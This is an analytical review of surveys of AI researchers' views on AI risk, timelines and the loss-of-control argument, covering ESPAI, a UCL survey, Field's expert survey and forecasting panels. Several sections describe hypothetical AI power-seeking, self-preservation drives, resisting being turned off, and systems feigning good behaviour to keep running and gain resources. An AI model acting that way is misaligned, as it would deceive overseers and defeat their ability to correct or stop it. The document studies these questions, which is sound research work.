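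The answers to the control question don't conflict with the scenario ratings, because they don't show that researchers see loss of control as the most likely cause of extinction. AI Impacts never asked for the probability of extinction from misuse or authoritarian rule, and the higher answers to the control question may be due to its wording. The scenario ratings compare loss of control with misuse, but not as causes of extinction. Someone could believe that misuse will do more harm over the next thirty years and that loss of control is more likely to end humanity. Someone else could give the same answers while believing that an engineered virus is the greater threat to humanity's survival.

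### Asking for one worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of offering a list of scenarios.

The survey team identified 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or computational language to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random sample of 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. After removing incomplete surveys and people who hadn't given consent, the team had 4,260 responses from people working in at least 92 countries. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The sample was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who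 study it.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand after topic-modelling software gave unhelpful results. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories, which the team revised to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares below add up to more than 100% across the full list.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
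| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The team defined malicious use as intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. The line between them isn't always clear, since one researcher whose answer the team gives as an example of misuse worried about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. Under either label, researchers often blamed the people using AI. One wrote that they were worried about how people would use systems far less intelligent than a superintelligence for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

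The 3.4% for existential risk amounts to about 126 people. This figure depends partly on how the team categorized answers, because they counted worries about alignment, loss of control and disempowerment separately. Adding those gives 8.4%, but counts some people twice if their answers fell into more than one category. The overlap can be roughly estimated from another group of categories: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Their separate shares add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. With a similar overlap, loss of control in the broad sense would have about 8%, close to misinformation. That is more than twice the figure for existential risk, but still a small minority.

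### Why the two surveys look so different

The contrast between 3.4% and ESPAI's results seems less dramatic when compared with the answers on other subjects. The matches in this table are only approximate because the wording and samples differ.

| Worry | ESPAI: substantial or extreme concern | UCL: named as the top worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
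| Jobs and economic powerlessness | 47% | 7.1% |
| AI with the wrong goals | 30–71% for each of two scenarios | 4.0% |

A much smaller share of people choose any given scenario when they can give only one answer. ESPAI respondents could express serious concern about any number of scenarios, while most people in the UCL survey had to leave out almost everything that worried them. The Delphi study falls between the two, because its experts could choose three of 24 areas of risk. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, about twice the share expected from random choice, and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence.

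The number of categories also affects the results. The UCL team coded misinformation, manipulation, fraud and low-quality AI content separately, but a survey with broader categories might have combined them. With about fifty categories, none is likely to get a large share of the answers unless many researchers are preoccupied with the same thing.

Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, so recent news and personal experience probably have more influence than they would on a checklist. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), and people working in companies were more likely than academics to name hype (7% against 4%). A checklist can remind people of dangers they had forgotten, but it can also make them worry about dangers they wouldn't have raised themselves. It is better for learning whether people take a particular danger seriously, while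 an open question is better for learning what they are thinking about.

In these surveys, researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting against people's wishes. Misuse leads in ESPAI's ratings, the UCL answers and the Delphi study's top concerns. This agreement across different formats is stronger evidence than any single ranking, although much of the misuse that researchers have in mind is far less serious than extinction.

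### Are researchers unconcerned about existential risk?

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the survey, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey paper, which Karanam co-wrote, claims more carefully that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. The data support the paper's claim but not the article's answer. If 3.4% naming existential risk meant that the other researchers weren't concerned about it, then 8.8% naming misinformation would mean that more than 90% weren't concerned about misinformation. That is very hard to believe, given that 86% of respondents to ESPAI were concerned about it.

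The 3.4% is better understood as a minimum. It includes only people who gave existential risk as their main worry or one of the few they listed. It leaves out those who take the risk seriously but didn't mention it because other things worry them more. To learn how many such people there are, the team would have had to ask respondents directly about existential risk, with "not at all concerned" as one of the options.

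O'Donovan and colleagues also think, more broadly, that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, rather than as a potential superintelligence. This fits poorly with another result from their survey, in which about 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have meant something fairly modest. But those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Even in that group the share was small, which supports the paper's narrower claim about priorities.

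The UCL team also criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for probabilities of catastrophe, which they argue leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This complaint is reasonable for the extinction questions, but it doesn't apply to the eleven scenarios. These included bias, inequality and loneliness, and respondents rated them without giving probabilities.

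AI Impacts, in turn, considers the UCL survey's methods weaker than its own, citing a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 4% counts only the responses that the UCL team kept for analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. If only completed surveys are counted, the rates are about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for ESPAI, which paid its respondents. It isn't obvious which way the lower response rate would bias the UCL results, since people worried about extinction and people tired of hearing about it might both have been especially keen to reply.

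The surveys' results could differ even without a low response rate. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but is certain that it will flood the next election with lies, might well name the lies when asked for a single worry. That researcher would then belong both to the majority in the AI Impacts survey who give extinction at least a 5% chance and to the 97% in the UCL survey who didn't mention it.

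## Do researchers accept the mechanisms behind loss of control?

Researchers may rank loss of control below misinformation because they consider it a more distant danger or because they don't believe the argument for it, and a ranking doesn't show which. ESPAI's 2023 round and Field's survey of 111 experts both included questions about parts of the argument, and together they give a rough idea of which parts researchers accept.

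### The argument in four steps

The argument has many versions, but most of them include these steps:

1. People build very capable AI systems that pursue goals, in the sense that they choose actions for their expected results.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Gaining power helps to achieve most goals, so these systems try to gain it.
4. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it in time.

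*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways the second step could happen. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing less dirt might cover its camera. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. If every training maze has a green exit, a robot might learn to look for green things, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with a red exit.

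AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI) gave some respondents computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why a small mistake in specifying a goal could have large effects. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can influence, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because its objective gives it no reason not to. For example, a delivery system scored only on speed would accept any increase in the risk of accidents to save one second.

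The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both might do better with more computers, even if neither values survival or power for its own sake.

For the fourth step, Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which training selects systems that appear to pursue the right goal. A sufficiently intelligent system with a different goal would also try to appear well behaved, so that people would keep it running and give it control of important resources. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence of good goals.

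The evidence for these steps was uneven in 2023, when ESPAI's respondents answered. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong empirical evidence of specification gaming, but judged the overall evidence for existential risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI "concerning but inconclusive". A well-informed researcher at the time could reasonably have accepted the second step and doubted the third.

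### What researchers expect of AI in 2043

More than half of the respondents who read Russell's argument thought it pointed to a very important problem, but their answers don't show which steps they found convincing. A separate set of questions is more useful for this. For each of eleven traits, between 649 and 667 people rated how likely it is that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems will have it in 2043. The totals differ mainly because a few people said they didn't understand a trait, so the same people probably rated all eleven.

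Grace and colleagues give percentages for three of the traits and describe some of the other results in words. AI Impacts didn't match the traits to steps in the argument, so the first column of this table is only approximate.

| Step | Trait of at least some systems in 2043 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems pursue goals | Can talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% say likely or very likely |
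| Goals differ from those intended | Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% say likely or very likely |
| | Frequently surprise humans | 69.1% say likely or very likely |
| Systems seek power | Take actions to attain power | Median below even chance |
| People fail to notice or correct this | Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, though no human intended it | Median at even chance or higher |
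| | Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median at even chance |

The 82.3% is weaker support for the second step than it may seem, because respondents could call the trait very likely without expecting any system to have the wrong goal. Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals includes a robot covering a camera, but it also includes a chess program winning with a brilliant sacrifice, which would delight its developers.

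Power-seeking was the only trait with a median below even chance, so at least half of respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely. If the same people rated every trait, at least 32% expected AI to find unexpected ways to achieve goals but doubted that it would take actions to attain power (82.3 + 50 − 100). This is the clearest sign in ESPAI that researchers stop accepting the argument at its third step. However, Grace and colleagues found no consensus on power-seeking, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

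Some respondents may have doubted instrumental convergence. Others may have accepted it but expected AI to be too weak in 2043 for it to matter, since the survey's combined forecast didn't reach even odds of HLMI until 2047. The word "power" may also have discouraged agreement by suggesting something closer to a coup, although a system that obtains extra computing time to finish a task also fits Russell's description. AI Impacts could test the effect of this wording by asking half of the next sample about "acquiring more resources than its developers intended" instead.

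Doubts about power-seeking are compatible with the survey's estimates of extinction. Someone who gives power-seeking a 25% chance, and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment, gets a total of 5%, the usual median. Someone who considers power-seeking almost certain but thinks people would nearly always stop it could give the same estimate.

According to thezvi, the answers about the eleven traits are inconsistent because some traits imply others. He also can't see how AI could avoid deceiving people in unintended ways by 2043. He is right that the traits are connected. A system that deceives people without anyone intending it has presumably found an unexpected way to achieve its goal, so respondents should rate unexpected methods at least as likely as deception. The published results are consistent with this rule, but counting the respondents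 who broke it would require comparing each person's answers in the raw data.

### Will people know why AI systems act as they do?

A system's wrong goals would be easier to notice if people knew the true reasons for its choices. ESPAI asked 912 respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know those reasons. The question defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision was right.

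| Chance that users will know the true reasons | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

About 61% thought it less likely than not, and 20% gave it better than even odds. Researchers agreed more on this than on power-seeking. This result supports part of the fourth step, but people don't always need to know a system's reasons to stop it. A bank can catch a thieving employee by checking the accounts, without knowing what the employee was thinking. Developers may also have tools that ordinary users lack.

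Grace and colleagues point out that the median answer to the similar question about 2043 was higher, at an even chance. But the 2028 question was about typical systems, while the 2043 question was about "at least some", and it is easier for a few systems to explain themselves accurately than for typical ones. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the wording and how much from optimism that researchers will learn to understand AI systems in the extra fifteen years.

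### Why the answers can't be multiplied into a risk estimate

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a simple way to turn these answers into a headline estimate. If an argument has five independent steps and someone gives each of them 50%, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If someone else gives each step 80%, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A moderate disagreement about each step therefore makes one headline estimate more than ten times the other.

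The steps are very unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a system has the wrong goals and a 50% chance that it seeks power. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But if they think a system with the wrong goals has an 80% chance of seeking power, the chance of both is 40%. If all five steps hold or fail together, the total is 50% for the first person and 80% for the second. If any two steps rule each other out, the total is zero.

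ESPAI asked about each trait separately, so we can't infer from its results how likely a respondent thinks power-seeking is in a system that already has the wrong goals, only how likely they think it is in general. Carlsmith avoids this problem by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

The phrase "at least some" causes a different problem, because a respondent could call a trait very likely while expecting to find it in only one system in twenty. If 50 leading systems in 2043 each had an independent 5% chance of having the trait, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The traits could also belong to different systems, with one deceiving its users and another seeking power. The argument about loss of control depends on them occurring in the same system, or at least in systems that work together.

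Because the question asked about "at least some" leading systems, the high ratings are less alarming than they look. But the low rating for power-seeking is more striking, because at least half of respondents thought it unlikely that even a few leading systems would seek power. The question is still relevant to the risk, since one sufficiently powerful system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

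The answer options are also too broad for calculating a combined probability. If "likely" meant 60–90%, as it did in the question about 2028, someone who called five independent steps likely could be giving them a combined probability anywhere from 8% to 59%. None of the traits in the table covers the final part of the argument, where people try to regain control and permanently fail.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

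Field asked about the mechanisms more directly, though the sample was much smaller. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% of the people contacted replied. Roughly two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also supported the study.

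Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections and counterarguments raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. AGI here means AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. The table shows each group's average ratings for the statements most relevant to loss of control.

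| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
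| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

About half of the experts accepted something close to instrumental convergence, and the three groups gave it similar ratings. They disagreed much more about the off switch, which academics rated 1.6 points higher than safety researchers did. So safety researchers and their colleagues may disagree mostly about the fourth step, whether people could stop a system with the wrong goals, rather than about whether it would resist.

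The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. Even so, if answers vary as much within each group as they do overall, the gap on the off switch is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and academics on self-preservation is less than one standard error, but with so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

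This seems to conflict with ESPAI, where researchers were most doubtful about the third step. Timing probably explains part of the difference. ESPAI asked about 2043, while Field asked about "sufficiently advanced" AIs without a date. Someone who expects such systems in 2070 could agree with Field's statement and still call power-seeking unlikely in ESPAI. Self-preservation may also sound more modest than attaining power. If these explanations are right, more researchers accept the mechanism in principle than ESPAI's question suggests, but many of them don't expect it to matter soon.

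### A tool or an agent?

Answers to several of these statements were correlated. People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals were more likely to think that we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

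In written comments, one participant said that large language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives, which contradicts the first step of the argument about loss of control. Another said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that people can turn off badly behaved AIs. A third thought the main mistake was to focus on rogue AI at all, and worried instead about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. That person could have a high headline estimate without accepting any step of the argument.

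The two views also went with different preferences about the pace of development. Experts who wanted AGI soon, though not as fast as possible, gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. Thinking that AI will be easy to switch off could make experts less inclined to delay it, but eagerness to build it could also lead them to think so.

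The data don't establish that these are two distinct world views. Field looked at which statements went together, not whether people fell into separate groups, and included correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The same correlations could appear if experts were spread along a spectrum from unworried to very worried, with many somewhere in the middle.

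### Which account of the danger is most convincing?

To see how experts react to different arguments, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages: an excerpt from the same Russell essay that ESPAI used, a warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about blocking the malicious use of AI. The WIRED article served as a baseline because it doesn't mention AGI or existential risk.

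Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. If their ratings varied about as much as their answers to the nine statements, a difference of half a point between two passages could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also can't show which route to catastrophe experts find most plausible, because the passages differ in style, age and author as well as in the danger they describe. A reader might prefer Russell's because he is a respected computer scientist. Several critical comments were about how the passages argued. One participant complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, which is an objection to a forecast of AI progress rather than to instrumental convergence. A better test would describe misuse, misalignment and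 authoritarian control at the same length and in the same style, and ask every participant to rate all three.

### Does knowing the argument make people more worried?

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the argument. Field asked how familiar they were with four AI safety concepts: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

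| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the survey results this is the share who knew it at least fairly well. People can also accept an idea without knowing its technical name. Since 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% of the experts must have expected these drives while barely knowing the term, if everyone answered both questions.

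Experts who knew more about these concepts were generally less dismissive of the risk. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we could always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those familiar with the concept thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. A difference of that size could be due to chance in such a small sample.

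The safety researchers may account for much of the larger gap. About 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% of them is roughly four people. If seven of the 25 were safety researchers, none of those seven can have agreed about the off switch, because even one rating of 4 would have raised their average above 1.29. The four who agreed would then all be among the other 18 or so experts, or 22% of them. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people the difference is no longer strong evidence.

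In ESPAI, which has a much larger sample, Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of 9% for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, compared with 5% among those who had thought little or very little about them. As with the question about control, a fairly small change in the answers could move the median that far.

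The same paper includes a more dramatic comparison that is probably a mistake. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table shows a median answer of 5% for the first group on that question, which is impossible if 71% of its members answered above 10%.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it. If so, teaching researchers about the arguments should make them more worried. But researchers who know the arguments would also be more worried on average if people who were already worried were more likely to seek them out. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and 60% of the worried ones read about safety, compared with 30% of the others. Then a third of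 the readers would be worried, compared with one in eight of the non-readers, even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

Grace and colleagues mention this possibility but don't choose between the two explanations, and both may be partly true. A third cause may also be involved. For example, working with people who take the risk seriously could make someone both more worried and more familiar with the terminology.

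Of the studies here, only Field's reading experiment assigned people to different arguments at random. Participants became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the argument. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of serious study, because the passage takes less than five minutes to read. To test those effects, someone would have to offer a longer course to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the two halves' views a year later.

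Four months of discussion in the XPT barely moved either group's forecasts, but the tournament had no comparison group, so this result is only a rough guide to the effects of longer exposure.

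## Do researchers agree on when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at all kinds of work. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by either 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording. The 2047 date came from 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the 2116 date came from 774 answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

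### Two dates for nearly the same event

In all three survey rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task (HLMI) long before they could do every occupation (FAOL). These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would still need a human, so FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does, or very soon after.

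| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the 50% dates | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or a ban on AI could have given later dates for FAOL. The FAOL group also had to first estimate when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and name another that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may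 also have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, although both questions asked only about feasibility. AI Impacts could test whether the occupation questions affected the dates by asking a random half of the HLMI group the same questions first.

Whatever its cause, the gap is strong evidence that researchers don't have a settled view of timing, because a researcher who had one would give similar dates to both questions. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the field's forecast leaves out the other answer, which is almost four times as far from 2023.

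The choice also affects how to read the extinction estimates. Suppose only AI capable of FAOL could cause extinction, and that such AI is certain to arrive eventually. If it has even odds of arriving by 2116, a hundred-year limit set in 2023 would exclude nearly half the chance of its arrival, and so roughly half the risk. But the mean estimate with that limit was only about a ninth lower than the mean without it. The extinction estimates therefore fit the HLMI date much better, unless researchers think that far less capable AI could cause extinction.

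### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also asked for dates in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Those who answered in years put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while those who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

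The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. To calculate it, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not be one that many researchers had in mind. If 51 researchers were certain HLMI would arrive in 2033 and 49 were certain it would arrive in 2100, the average would reach 51% in 2033, so the group's forecast would be 2033. If two people then switched from the early date to the late one, the forecast would jump to 2100. Real answers are less extreme, but Grace and colleagues describe the range of answers as wide.

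Many researchers thought they disagreed with their peers about when HLMI would arrive. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

A third method gave a date close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the gap to human-level performance their own area of AI had closed since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues projected when the rest would close at that pace. The median projection was 19 years. This makes 2047 look more reasonable than 2116, but human-level performance in one area is much easier to reach than HLMI.

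### What changed in a year

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The change of sample doesn't explain the HLMI shift, because researchers from the venues added in 2023 gave nearly the same date as those from the original two. The answer format doesn't explain it either, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, even though the date is unreliable.

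It's less clear what they had learnt. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date from the steps leading to it, earlier dates for those steps would explain most of the change. They may instead have moved the HLMI date because of a general impression that AI was speeding up.

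The extinction estimates hardly moved over the same period. This is consistent with the earlier arrival dates, since the general question about extinction has no deadline and a person can expect AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. But someone who thinks safety research needs time should worry more if they expect AI sooner. Either few researchers reasoned this way, or they chose their extinction estimates without thinking about dates.

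### What happens after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and development and speeds up its own improvement. One group rated an argument that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Other groups assumed that HLMI existed and gave probabilities for what would follow. The table shows the median answers that Grace and colleagues report. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each round.

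| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers' views on how fast AI would improve after HLMI barely changed in seven years, while their predicted arrival dates moved by more than a decade. One reason may be that the questions about improvement ask respondents to assume HLMI already exists, so expecting it sooner would not affect their answers. The medians could also have hidden some change, because people favour round numbers and the middle option for the argument covers 20 percentage points.

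Stable medians also don't show that researchers agree with one another. Grace and colleagues report only that a majority gave the argument a roughly even or better chance of being correct.

The speed of improvement matters for loss of control because it determines how long people have to notice and correct a system with the wrong goals. A researcher whose answers matched the medians would expect explosive progress eventually but think it will probably take more than two years. That researcher could give the same extinction estimate as someone who expects an explosion within months, but have a very different catastrophe in mind.

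### Twenty-five interviews

By 2025, AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

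The researchers largely agreed on how AI would come to automate AI research. Seventeen described systems that first help with programming, then handle parts of a research project, and finally run whole research cycles by themselves. One professor predicted that companies would then try to remove humans from the process, because people would be the bottleneck. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

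The participants disagreed about when AI research would be automated and how much this would speed up progress. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Even the 20 who named the same risk may have feared different catastrophes, since automated research could produce systems that nobody can control or give one company enormous power over everyone else. The participants' two most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress hidden from the public. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release.

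The sample probably exaggerates the level of concern. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". They recruited another ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. These methods made people who already take the idea seriously more likely to be included, so the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be applied to the whole field. The disagreement over speed is stronger evidence, because it appeared even in this group.

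### Agreement on speed, disagreement on consequences

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that separated these issues more precisely. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in the methods that use it.

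The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the original disagreement was apparently about whether AI would reach that level in time.

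The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. According to METR, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level. The superforecasters were divided on that and doubted that even human-level AI would overcome the physical obstacles to such rapid change.

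With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed the medians considerably, and METR warns that some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The gap over extreme events is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the eight were not a representative sample, so it may not hold for other experts. If it does, better forecasts of AI progress would settle only part of the dispute about catastrophe. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about timing, because people who doubt that great harm will come by 2029 may still expect it much later, even after 2100.

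### A larger panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts since June 2025 from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

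The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is about 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but it is a decade later than ESPAI's date for HLMI.

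This is surprising, because HLMI is harder to achieve. It includes physical tasks and has to cost less than human workers. The ESPAI respondents also answered three years earlier, and AI has progressed rapidly since then. LEAP's experts may be more cautious, or its detailed definition may have made them think of more obstacles. Requiring the panel to agree that AGI exists may also have pushed the date back.

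Other groups expect advanced AI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey whose typical participant was a junior AI professional. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Only 38% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Groups that give similar dates can still be very uncertain about them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that experts in the XPT dated advanced AI to 2046, almost the same as ESPAI's 2047, but with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2097.

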